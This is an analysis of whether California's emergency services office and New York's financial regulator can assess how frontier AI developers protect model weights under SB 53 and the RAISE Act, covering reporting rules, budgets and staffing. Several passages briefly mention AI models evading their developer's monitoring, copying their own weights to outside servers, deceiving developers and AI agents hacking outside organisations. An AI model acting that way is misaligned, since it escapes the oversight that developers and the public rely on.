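# Can the California and New York agencies overseeing frontier AI assess how well developers protect model weights?

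## What are California and New York asking their agencies to oversee?

California and New York have each passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Each law names one state agency to receive safety information from the companies that build these models. California chose the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), better known for helping the state respond to earthquakes and wildfires. New York chose its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The largest companies must address, among other subjects, how they keep other people from altering or stealing their models.

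### Model weights and who would steal them

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them. The weights are more or less random at the start of training. The developer's computers then repeatedly run text through the model, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the weights to improve the predictions, often for months. Nearly everything the finished model can do, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in software, depends on the final weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

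A model's weights take a great deal of computation to produce but are easy to copy. The two laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the scale of the chips in AI data centres, would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips running together without a pause would need nearly four months. If the finished model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, it takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

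A state attacker, meaning a hacking or espionage operation that a government runs or backs, has several reasons to want a model's weights. Stealing them saves the cost of training, and a country short of advanced chips may gain a model it could not train even with the money. An intelligence service can also study its copy for weaknesses in the version that everyone else is using. Most important for public safety, the developer loses control over how the stolen copy is used. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for misuse, block accounts and filter dangerous answers, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot get the copy back. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

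Criminals might also want the weights, but governments are likelier to have the expensive hardware and expertise needed to run a model of this size. The dangers that concerned California's legislature do not depend on who is using the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the statute, opens with the legislature's findings, which list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the possible catastrophes.

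Outsiders have almost no way of knowing how well a company protects its model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so even the company may not notice a theft. Developers also cannot safely publish a full account of their defences, because it would help attackers. Both laws therefore let a developer redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity, provided that it keeps the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describes and justifies what it removed.

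Evidence from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024 suggests that the secrecy goes further than security requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and listed safety and security practices among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

### The two laws

Both states classify companies by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk and secure their weights. Both statutes define catastrophic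 risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The revenue test spares young companies a burden, but it is a poor way to decide who must disclose their weight security. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little could train a model well above the compute threshold without having to publish how it protects the weights.

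California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, came first. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks on their own websites, including a description of the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Cal OES instead receives two kinds of submission, listed on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*: reports of critical safety incidents, which frontier developers of any size must file within 15 days of discovery, and confidential summaries of how large developers assess the catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally due every three months. The page belongs to the California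 Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the cyber unit inside Cal OES. The law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service copied weights without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report it on that ground.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident, and also requires large developers to cover weight security in their frameworks. It creates an office inside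 DFS to administer the act. The office will receive incident reports within 72 hours, the same periodic summaries of internal use that California requires, and a disclosure statement in which each large developer identifies itself, its main owners and its contacts. Large developers must also pay for the office's work.

The amendment dropped the New York law's ban on releasing high-risk models and moved oversight to the state's financial regulator. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had them send their safety protocols to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the attorney general, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity",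 as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It made its first full-time hire only that September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

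### Why the job fell to the states

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, although defending companies against foreign spies seems like federal work. The main federal initiative, President Biden's executive order on safe and secure AI, ended with the change of administration, and President Trump's order of January 2025 directed federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office presented it as filling the gap left by Congress and the White House (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Three months later, Hochul gave much the same reason for signing New York's RAISE Act, complaining that the federal government "lags behind" (quoted in GRC Report, *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*). She signed it just over a week after Trump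 issued another order, aimed at state AI rules.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law of this type, after California and New York.

Congress may override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft that surfaced in September would go further, both letting federal officials block the release of unsafe models and displacing state law, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Even as drafts, the bills matter to the two agencies, because a state has less reason to build an expensive team of security specialists if Congress may abolish its task within a year or two.

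### Three ways to check a claim about security

Neither state sets a minimum level of protection for weights. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to legislative staff in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last days in the legislature. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' objections, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The working group had recommended "trust but verify", with mechanisms for checking safety claims independently, and its three leaders welcomed the final act as a step toward that approach. On weight security, the act relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

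In both states, the attorney general can still seek penalties from a large developer that makes a materially false statement about its framework or fails to comply with it. But the duty to be truthful has force only if someone can find out that a statement is false. There are three ways to find out, and they differ considerably in what they reveal. Suppose a developer claims in its framework that only 40 employees can copy the weights of its newest model.

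Document review means judging the company's security from what it has written. A reviewer would compare the framework with the internal access policy, if the company provides it, and might notice that the figure of 40 leaves out contractors, or that the policy has no rule for removing people who change jobs. These findings are useful, and one well-trained person can make them from a desk. But the reviewer will be satisfied with a clear, consistent policy even if it is two years out of date.

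An inspection would get past that problem, because the inspector examines systems and records and talks to staff at the company. The inspector asks an administrator for the live list of accounts that can read the stored weights. It includes the 40 employees, along with 25 automated accounts that run training jobs and a group of administrators who have no access today but could grant it to themselves in a minute, so the company's claim is accurate only on paper. The inspector can also check the logs to see which accounts have read the files lately, and may learn from engineers that people share passwords when a deadline is close. However, inspectors depend heavily on the company's own map of its systems and tend to miss routes to the weights that the company has never thought of.

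Authorised experts can look for those by attacking the defences, which is called adversarial testing. The testers might start with the laptop and password of an ordinary employee outside the 40 and try to get the weights out. They might find that the servers that answer customers' questions must hold the weights in memory, and that a software flaw lets any engineer who can send those servers a job read that memory, which no list of permissions would show. A successful attack disproves the company's claim, but a failed one is harder to interpret because its value depends on how skilled the testers were, how long they had and what the company allowed them to try. Even if a hired team fails for two weeks, a foreign intelligence service might succeed given two years, so specialists grade defences by the strength of the attacker they should withstand.

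Each method also requires more of the agency than the one before. To read an internal policy, an agency needs the right to demand it and someone who understands it. To inspect, it needs a right of entry or the company's consent, and staff who know how large computing clusters work. To test, it needs permission to break into a private company's systems, people skilled enough to do it, pay or contracts competitive enough to attract them, and a safe place to keep the findings, which would show a thief how to steal the weights. How effectively Cal OES or DFS can oversee the protection of model weights depends on whether it has the legal power, people and money for any of the three.

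## What can California's emergency services office learn about a developer's security?

Under SB 53 (California Business and Professions Code sections 22757.10 to 22757.16), Cal OES may read what developers publish and file, but it cannot demand anything more. The act gives developers several ways to inform the state, and only the published framework has to cover the protection of model weights.

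### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights". In AGORA's copy of the statute, the subjects that bear less directly on security include the use of national and international standards, the role of third parties in checking precautions, and the response to critical safety incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

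The act does not define "unreleased." The word probably covers any weights the company has not made public, including those of a model that millions of people use through a website, since those users never receive the weights. The act elsewhere uses "deploy" for making a model available to customers, which suggests that legislators meant something different by "unreleased." But a company could argue that the duty ends once it launches a model. Its framework could then leave out the servers that answer customers' questions, even though they hold the weights in memory.

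The framework need only describe how the company "approaches" each subject. The draft of July 2025 required descriptions "in specific detail", according to an analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text dropped the phrase. The act also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a large developer that departs from its own framework risks a fine. A company that writes that only 40 employees can copy the weights of its newest model breaks the law if it later gives access to 60, but if it writes only that it limits access to authorised staff, it can authorise as many as it likes. A reader at Cal OES could compare the figure of 40 with other evidence, but could do very little with "authorised staff".

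Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. A company may choose to describe the new model's security in the report, but the act does not require it.

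A company can redact these documents to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. No provision entitles Cal OES to read the full text that the company must keep, so the office sees the same redacted version as the public. The attorney general, who has general powers to subpoena records, could probably get the full version, but would first need some reason to investigate.

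### What reaches Cal OES in confidence

The summaries that large developers send to Cal OES cover only catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use of a model by the company's own staff and software, often before customers have access. A typical worry is that a model writing the company's code might get around the systems that monitor it. Internal-use risk overlaps with weight security in one case, because a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be evading its developer's control. Theft by an employee or a foreign hacker is not a risk from internal use, so a company can leave it out.

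Companies normally send Cal OES the summaries every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. The act does not specify how long or detailed the summaries must be, or how often a company must carry out the underlying assessments. Under the July 2025 draft, companies would have published the actual assessments.

Incident reports are even shorter. A developer must state when the event happened, why it qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and must include a "short and plain statement" describing it. The developer need not explain how an attacker got in, which systems the attacker reached or whether the vulnerability has been fixed. It may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident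 breaks the act but cannot be fined under it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and the usual 15-day deadline still applies. That authority may be a police force instead of Cal OES. Legislative staff defended this arrangement in September 2025, arguing that such authorities could respond faster than Cal OES, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

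Members of the public can file incident reports through the same online portal as developers. A security researcher who found a stolen model for sale could report it there, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports.

A company's own engineers know the most about its weak points, but SB 53 does not protect them if they report those weaknesses to Cal OES. It protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents only when they take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An older law protects workers who report illegal conduct more generally, but weak security is not illegal under SB 53 unless it departs from the company's own framework. Late amendments removed contractors from the new protections, so outside experts hired to test a company's defences are not covered.

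### A theft that nobody has to report

Suppose a foreign intelligence service spends two months inside a large developer's network and copies the weights of its most capable model. The company's security team finds traces of the intrusion on 1 March. The theft is not known to have hurt anyone. The developer must report the event to Cal OES only if it fits one of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

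| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the theft qualify on 1 March? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. The spies have the weights, but nobody is dead or injured. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Almost certainly not. The harm must be on a catastrophic scale and involve certain conduct by a model. |
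| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, again because there is no injury. |
| Deception by a model against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | No. The spies deceived the company, and the model did not. |

A lawyer arguing that the theft meets the definition would probably use the catastrophic-risk category, which covers property damage above $1 billion as well as deaths. The act counts intangible property, and a leading model could be worth more than $1 billion. But the company still has its own copy, and the act excludes any fall in the value of its shares. A bigger obstacle is that the damage must come from an incident in which a frontier model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful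 human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Human spies copying a file would not meet that requirement. The argument would be stronger if the intruder were an AI agent working almost unsupervised, though the loss would still have to exceed $1 billion.

The 24-hour rule does not help either. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and the theft does not count as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Even if the developer knew that an intelligence service was preparing to use the stolen model against a power grid, neither deadline would start.

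Now suppose that in June the service uses its copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, so the developer has 15 days from discovering this to report it. But the developer may never connect the attack with its model, because the copy runs on the service's own machines and sends no records back. Even if investigators suspect a link, the developer could doubt in good faith that the theft "results in" the death, since the act does not explain that phrase. Cal OES would then hear about the theft months after it happened, if at all.

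The company could volunteer the information in March. But the act exempts incident reports from California's public records law only if they concern critical safety incidents, and this theft is not one. Other exemptions might keep the report confidential, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise the company to call the FBI and not tell Cal OES. If a large developer promised in its framework to notify the state of any theft of weights, the attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise.

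An earlier draft, from July 2025, required developers to report unauthorised access to weights to the attorney general, whether or not it hurt anyone. By early September, legislators had limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, to meet opponents' concerns. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a bill tracker's record, lists the last amendments on 5 September and the Assembly's vote on 12 September, so critics had a week to react to the final wording. Some narrowing was sensible, because the July wording would have covered an employee who opened the wrong folder, but a duty to report confirmed copying would have solved that problem. The act's whistleblower chapter defines these incidents to include thefts that cause only "damage to, or loss of, property", but that definition governs which employees the chapter protects and does not require developers to report anything.

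The definition has since drawn criticism for another reason, because it did not cover incidents in 2026 in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered the omission a mistake. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition, but did not mention the theft of weights.

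### What Cal OES may do with what it receives

SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up the reporting channels, protect what comes through them, review developers' incident reports and write an annual summary. It may also pass some reports on and accept certain federal rules in place of California's. The act gives it no power to make a company answer questions or hand over documents, enter a building, test a system, set a security standard or impose a fine. Staff can ask a developer how attackers got in, and a company that values good relations may well answer, but it can refuse. The heads of California's state departments have a general power to subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction, but it is unclear whether Cal OES could use it here, since SB 53 gives the office no enforcement role. In practice, Cal OES can review only documents that companies have written for it.

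Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A court may order a large developer to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Poor security is not in itself a violation, so the attorney general has no case under the act if spies steal the weights of a company that fully followed a modest framework.

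By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which only the Legislature can change. Its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so no agency has a standing duty to reconsider the rule that excludes a silent theft.

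Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and security more broadly. Passing a report of stolen weights to federal agencies could be the most valuable thing Cal OES does with it, since those agencies have counter-intelligence staff and Cal OES does not. The sharing clause does not cover the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. It also does not mention New York. "Appropriate state agencies" might include DFS, but the phrase more naturally means California's own agencies.

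All of these reports are exempt from the public records law, but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still worried about the agency's own security. They told legislators that "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors" might get hold of the summaries, and that without ironclad safeguards the law could make people less safe. The concern is fair, but developers have to disclose so little about their defences in the summaries that a thief would not gain much from them. The concern would become more serious if the state began to collect the detailed findings needed for a real assessment.

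The public will learn less than Cal OES does. From 1 January 2027 the office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If it lists no thefts of weights, that would mean only that no developer had reported a theft that led to death or injury.

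The act allows Cal OES to make only one kind of regulation, and it could reduce the incident reports the office receives. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal standard can then satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following it, even if it doesn't require a report to California. Breaking the federal standard counts as breaking SB 53, and Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying. This saves companies from reporting twice, but Cal OES would depend on the federal government to tell it about incidents. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A defence contract that forbade a company to disclose a breach might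 therefore prevent the state from learning even about a theft that caused a death.

### Why California chose a lighter law

A year before SB 53, the Legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, also by Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used roughly the same amount of computation as SB 53's threshold. Developers would have had to put cybersecurity safeguards in place before training began, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted copies of their records and asked a court to order changes. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for a $100 million training run, ten times SB 53's maximum. Developers would also have had to report theft of weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical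 harm, so the company in the example would probably have had to report by 4 March.

An early version of SB 1047 would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a specialist regulator funded by fees from developers. Legislators later replaced it with a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, which would have had to approve new regulations before they took effect, according to the bill-tracking site Legiplex. Neither would have been an inspection body, but the division would have had its own income to hire technical staff. SB 53 charges developers no fee and creates no specialist body. It gives the job to the emergency services office, which must do it alongside its other work.

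Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. The working group he then convened faced what researchers call the evidence dilemma, in which rules made too early may not work and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

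SB 53 was supposed to rely on disclosure instead of detailed technical rules. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version of the bill as building on the group's advice to "trust, but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose enough to inform later laws, and public bodies check what they say. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill for similar reasons. It told legislators that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and that without such a law competition might push companies to cut back their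 safety and disclosure programmes.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Business groups objected to fining companies $1 million for what might be a paperwork error and unsuccessfully asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They had already won a lower maximum penalty and the removal of audits.

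The case for learning before regulating was reasonable in 2025 for dangers such as loss of control, where experts disagreed about what a company should do. It is much weaker for the theft of weights, because banks and armed forces have protected valuable files from spies for decades and inspectors know many of the questions to ask. If the purpose of the act is to gather evidence, leaving out thefts that have not yet hurt anyone defeats it, because those are the cases the state could learn from before harm occurs. Ziosi and the other contributors concluded that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom has moved some way back towards SB 1047, the bill he rejected. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described his September order as reviving parts of it, and the recommendations that followed,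 in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include independent testing and standards set by the state.

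## Who does this work in California, and with what money?

Cal OES has funding for two positions to work on SB 53, at $618,000 a year. Governor Newsom requested them in his budget for 2026-27, the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026. The Legislature approved the full amount in June as ongoing funding, according to the floor report of the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026). The money comes from the General Fund, which also pays for prisons and courts. In New York, large developers must pay for the office that oversees them.

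### Two positions in an agency of 1,914

Legislative staff described the job narrowly in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The money is to establish one channel for reports of critical safety incidents and another for the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. Staff listed no job titles or required skills. They also did not mention analysing the submissions, although SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports.

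Newsom's proposal gave Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions in all. SB 53 accounts for about 0.02% of the money and roughly 0.1% of the positions. Excluding the $2.4 billion for grants and disaster funding, its share of the money is still only about 0.1%.

Cal OES's two positions for receiving safety reports from AI developers cost $309,000 each, or $618,000 in total. That would normally include benefits and overheads as well as salaries, and part of it may pay for the portal's software. In the same budget, Cal OES received slightly more, $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for rescuing household pets during evacuations. Newsom had requested three positions for that work, or about $223,000 each. The SB 53 employees may therefore be more senior than the pet planners, or there may be some money left over for contracts.

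Two other departments work on SB 53. A separate 2025 law, AB 979, also requires Cal OES to write a guide to sharing information about AI and cyberattacks. In June, the Legislature approved the amounts below for Cal OES and the Department of Justice. The Department of Technology's figures are requests, which Senate staff recommended approving.

| Department | Purpose | Positions requested | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | Cost per position, 2026-27 |
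|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | SB 53 reporting channels | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| Cal OES | AB 979 guide | 2 | $717,000 | $463,000 | $358,500 |
| Justice | SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million | $275,000 |
| Technology | SB 53 | 1 | $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, plus one manager's pay | One manager's pay | Unclear |
| Technology | AB 979 | 1 temporary | $408,000 | $286,000 | Unclear |

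If the Department of Technology's request went through, SB 53 supports 11 positions across the three departments, at a first-year cost of about $3.2 million plus the manager's pay. None of the descriptions in the budget committees' reports includes checking how developers protect their weights.

### How Cal OES got the job without a cost estimate

The Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out what the bill would cost Cal OES. Senate budget staff pointed this out in March 2026, noting that most of the agency's other requests matched the estimates made while the Legislature was considering the bills. The administration said the analysis omitted Cal OES's costs because of late amendments.

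The California Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs the costs of bills, heard SB 53 on 20 August 2025. Its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covered the July version, which sent incident reports to the attorney general. Amendments in early September sent them to Cal OES instead, after the committee had finished with the bill. AB 979, by contrast, went through the ordinary process. Cal OES told legislators in August 2025 that AB 979 would cost about $713,000 in the first year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025), and the eventual budget was $717,000.

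A budget hearing on 5 March 2026 gave legislators another chance to ask whether two positions were enough, but the subcommittee had put the request on a list of items it did not plan to discuss. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026), the agency's acting director, Tina Curry, spoke in her opening statement about the World Cup, the Olympics, recovery from the Los Angeles fires and a troubled replacement for the state's 9-1-1 system. She mentioned the SB 53 money only as part of a group of requests for carrying out new laws.

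The money also arrived late. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the new fiscal year, so Cal OES presumably opened its portal with existing staff. Its first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, so anyone hired with the new money would have had less than six months to learn the job.

### Lawyers and a technology manager

The Department of Justice, through which the attorney general enforces the act, received eight SB 53 positions, four times as many as Cal OES. The budget committees did not say how many of the eight are for lawyers.

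In the same budget, the department also requested $1.1 million a year to pursue illegal online gambling. The money would cover two lawyers, a legal secretary, and outside consultants and expert witnesses. The department expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that ratio of staff to cases, eight positions could handle perhaps three to five cases at once if they did nothing else.

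As the gambling team also shows, the department usually gets technical knowledge by hiring experts for particular cases. That would work well enough in a lawsuit over a false statement about weight security. An expert could examine the company's systems and testify that 200 people had access to the weights when the company had reported 40 in its framework. But the department would hire the expert only after somebody had begun to doubt the company's figure.

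The Department of Technology asked for one information technology manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. According to an April agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026), the main duty is to review the act's definitions each year, but the administration also included "technical and risk assessments" of what frontier models could do to the state and its residents. These assessments are the closest any of the SB 53 requests comes to technical analysis, but they concern the dangers models pose, and a consultant could complete them without learning anything about how a company stores its weights. The manager would also be the main contact with Cal OES and the attorney general, so one person may end up coordinating the state's technical view of frontier AI.

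### What Cal-CSIC does

Cal-CSIC, the cyber unit that hosts the SB 53 reporting portal, is the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work under a 2018 statute. Cal OES runs it with the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. Cal-CSIC also works with the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence about threats.

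The centre's staff issue warnings about new attacks, help victims remove intruders and examine compromised machines for evidence. They also offer lighter checks, which Cal OES describes on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These include scanning a network's perimeter (the machines that anyone on the internet can reach) for known flaws and searching criminal marketplaces for an organisation's stolen passwords. Analysts can also study records of which machines exchanged data and how much, which might reveal a large file leaving the network.

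The fullest account of this work is Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), which the Legislature requested. It mostly covers the year to June 2024, when the centre's analysts produced 111 advisories, often working beyond normal hours to keep up with requests. The centre's forensics laboratory became fully operational and supported federal criminal investigations. Cal OES expected that analysing threats from generative AI would alone require output to triple.

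The report does not give a total headcount. The four partners' joint budget proposal for 2023-24 covered 26 positions, and all but two were filled by the time Cal OES wrote the report. The partners may assign other staff too, and the Military Department can send more people when an incident is too big for the centre. So the cyber unit probably has a few dozen people to cover the whole state government.

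Recruiting them has been difficult. California hires civil servants into set job classes, and Cal OES reported that the state's IT job classes no longer met the needs of its cyber programme. It cited a national survey in which 54% of respondents said their pay was not competitive. Most state security chiefs said they had lost good candidates because hiring took too long. In the summer of 2024 the centre stopped hiring while the state decided which vacant positions to cut, though it eventually kept them all. Specialists who understand AI computing clusters would probably be even harder to recruit, because AI companies also want them.

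Cal OES assessed its own work in that report and found progress on all ten weaknesses it had identified. But it also reported that the centre held no training exercises of its own in 2023-24, and that a planned scorecard of cyber risk across California still lacked much of the data it needed.

Outsiders have been harsher about another technical project at Cal OES, the new 9-1-1 system. The agency expected to finish it by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now plans to finish in 2030. Senate staff wrote in the March agenda that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges". A different division runs the 9-1-1 project, so its troubles are weak evidence of how skilled the centre's analysts are.

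When legislators doubted what they were told about the complicated 9-1-1 project, they set aside money in the June budget to check it. The budget includes up to $8.4 million for independent oversight and verification, $2 million for a technical evaluation and $1 million for an audit. The $2 million would cover more than three years of Cal OES's work on SB 53. The Legislature has set aside nothing comparable for checking what AI developers say about their security.

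### New AI work at the centre

The centre has gained two other AI tasks since the Legislature passed SB 53, both to help defend other organisations against attacks. AB 979, which Newsom signed on 3 October 2025, requires it to write the California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook to help AI developers, state departments and others share information about threats. The playbook is due in January 2027, and the Department of Technology planned to have a temporary employee working on it with the centre by September 2026, according to an April agenda of the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026). That employee would also look for vulnerabilities in state departments' uses of AI.

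The playbook might indirectly help protect model weights. If it leads the centre's analysts to talk regularly with AI companies' security teams, those teams may be more willing to call the centre when they find an intruder. But the work is temporary. Cal OES's funding for it falls by about a third in the second year, and the Department of Technology's funding ends after that.

Newsom announced the second task, the AI Cyber Defense Program, on 10 August 2026. It responds to AI developers' recent disclosures that their models could carry out sophisticated cyber operations on their own in controlled tests, and to attackers' use of AI to work more cheaply. The centre is to use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents, and the state is to give local governments and operators of critical infrastructure access to better defences (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor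 Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). Every state agency must also appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. The announcement does not address the security of the companies that build the models.

The governor's office named no budget for the programme. Three weeks later, legislators passed *Assembly Bill No. 113* (California Legislature, 2026), which revised many appropriations, including Cal OES's main one, so the programme may have received some money. The sum is unlikely to be large. The bill mostly filled in spending that legislators had already agreed in June, and it raised General Fund spending by less than $100 million statewide, according to an August analysis by the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026).

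The centre's ordinary work is growing because federal help is shrinking. The governor's office said the Trump administration's proposed budget would cut CISA by about 30%. Federal funding also ended in late 2025 for a national organisation that monitors threats for state and local governments, and California now pays for its public bodies' membership. Almost everyone else with cyber skills in the two SB 53 employees' agency has a more urgent job.

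### Defending a network and judging a company

The centre could help an AI developer that had just lost its weights, but only if the developer chose to call. If the company that finds traces of spies on 1 March called the centre's incident line, which is open to private firms, analysts could copy the memory and disks of the affected servers, study any malicious software they found and compare it with what other victims had reported. They could also ask their federal contacts whether the same group had attacked anyone else. The centre has some experience of state attackers. Cal OES lists the SolarWinds affair, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a routine software update, among the incidents its staff have handled.

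The centre has much less experience of judging the company's defences before a theft. The assessments it describes in most detail are of public bodies. California measures its departments against Cal-Secure, a security roadmap it published in 2021, whose basic measures are meant to bring them up to "a minimum level". Cal OES wrote that good routine habits, which it calls cyber hygiene, are "capable of preventing most attacks". That minimum is a sensible aim for a department with old computers and a small security team. An AI developer probably reached it long ago, and routine precautions do not stop the attackers who matter most for its weights.

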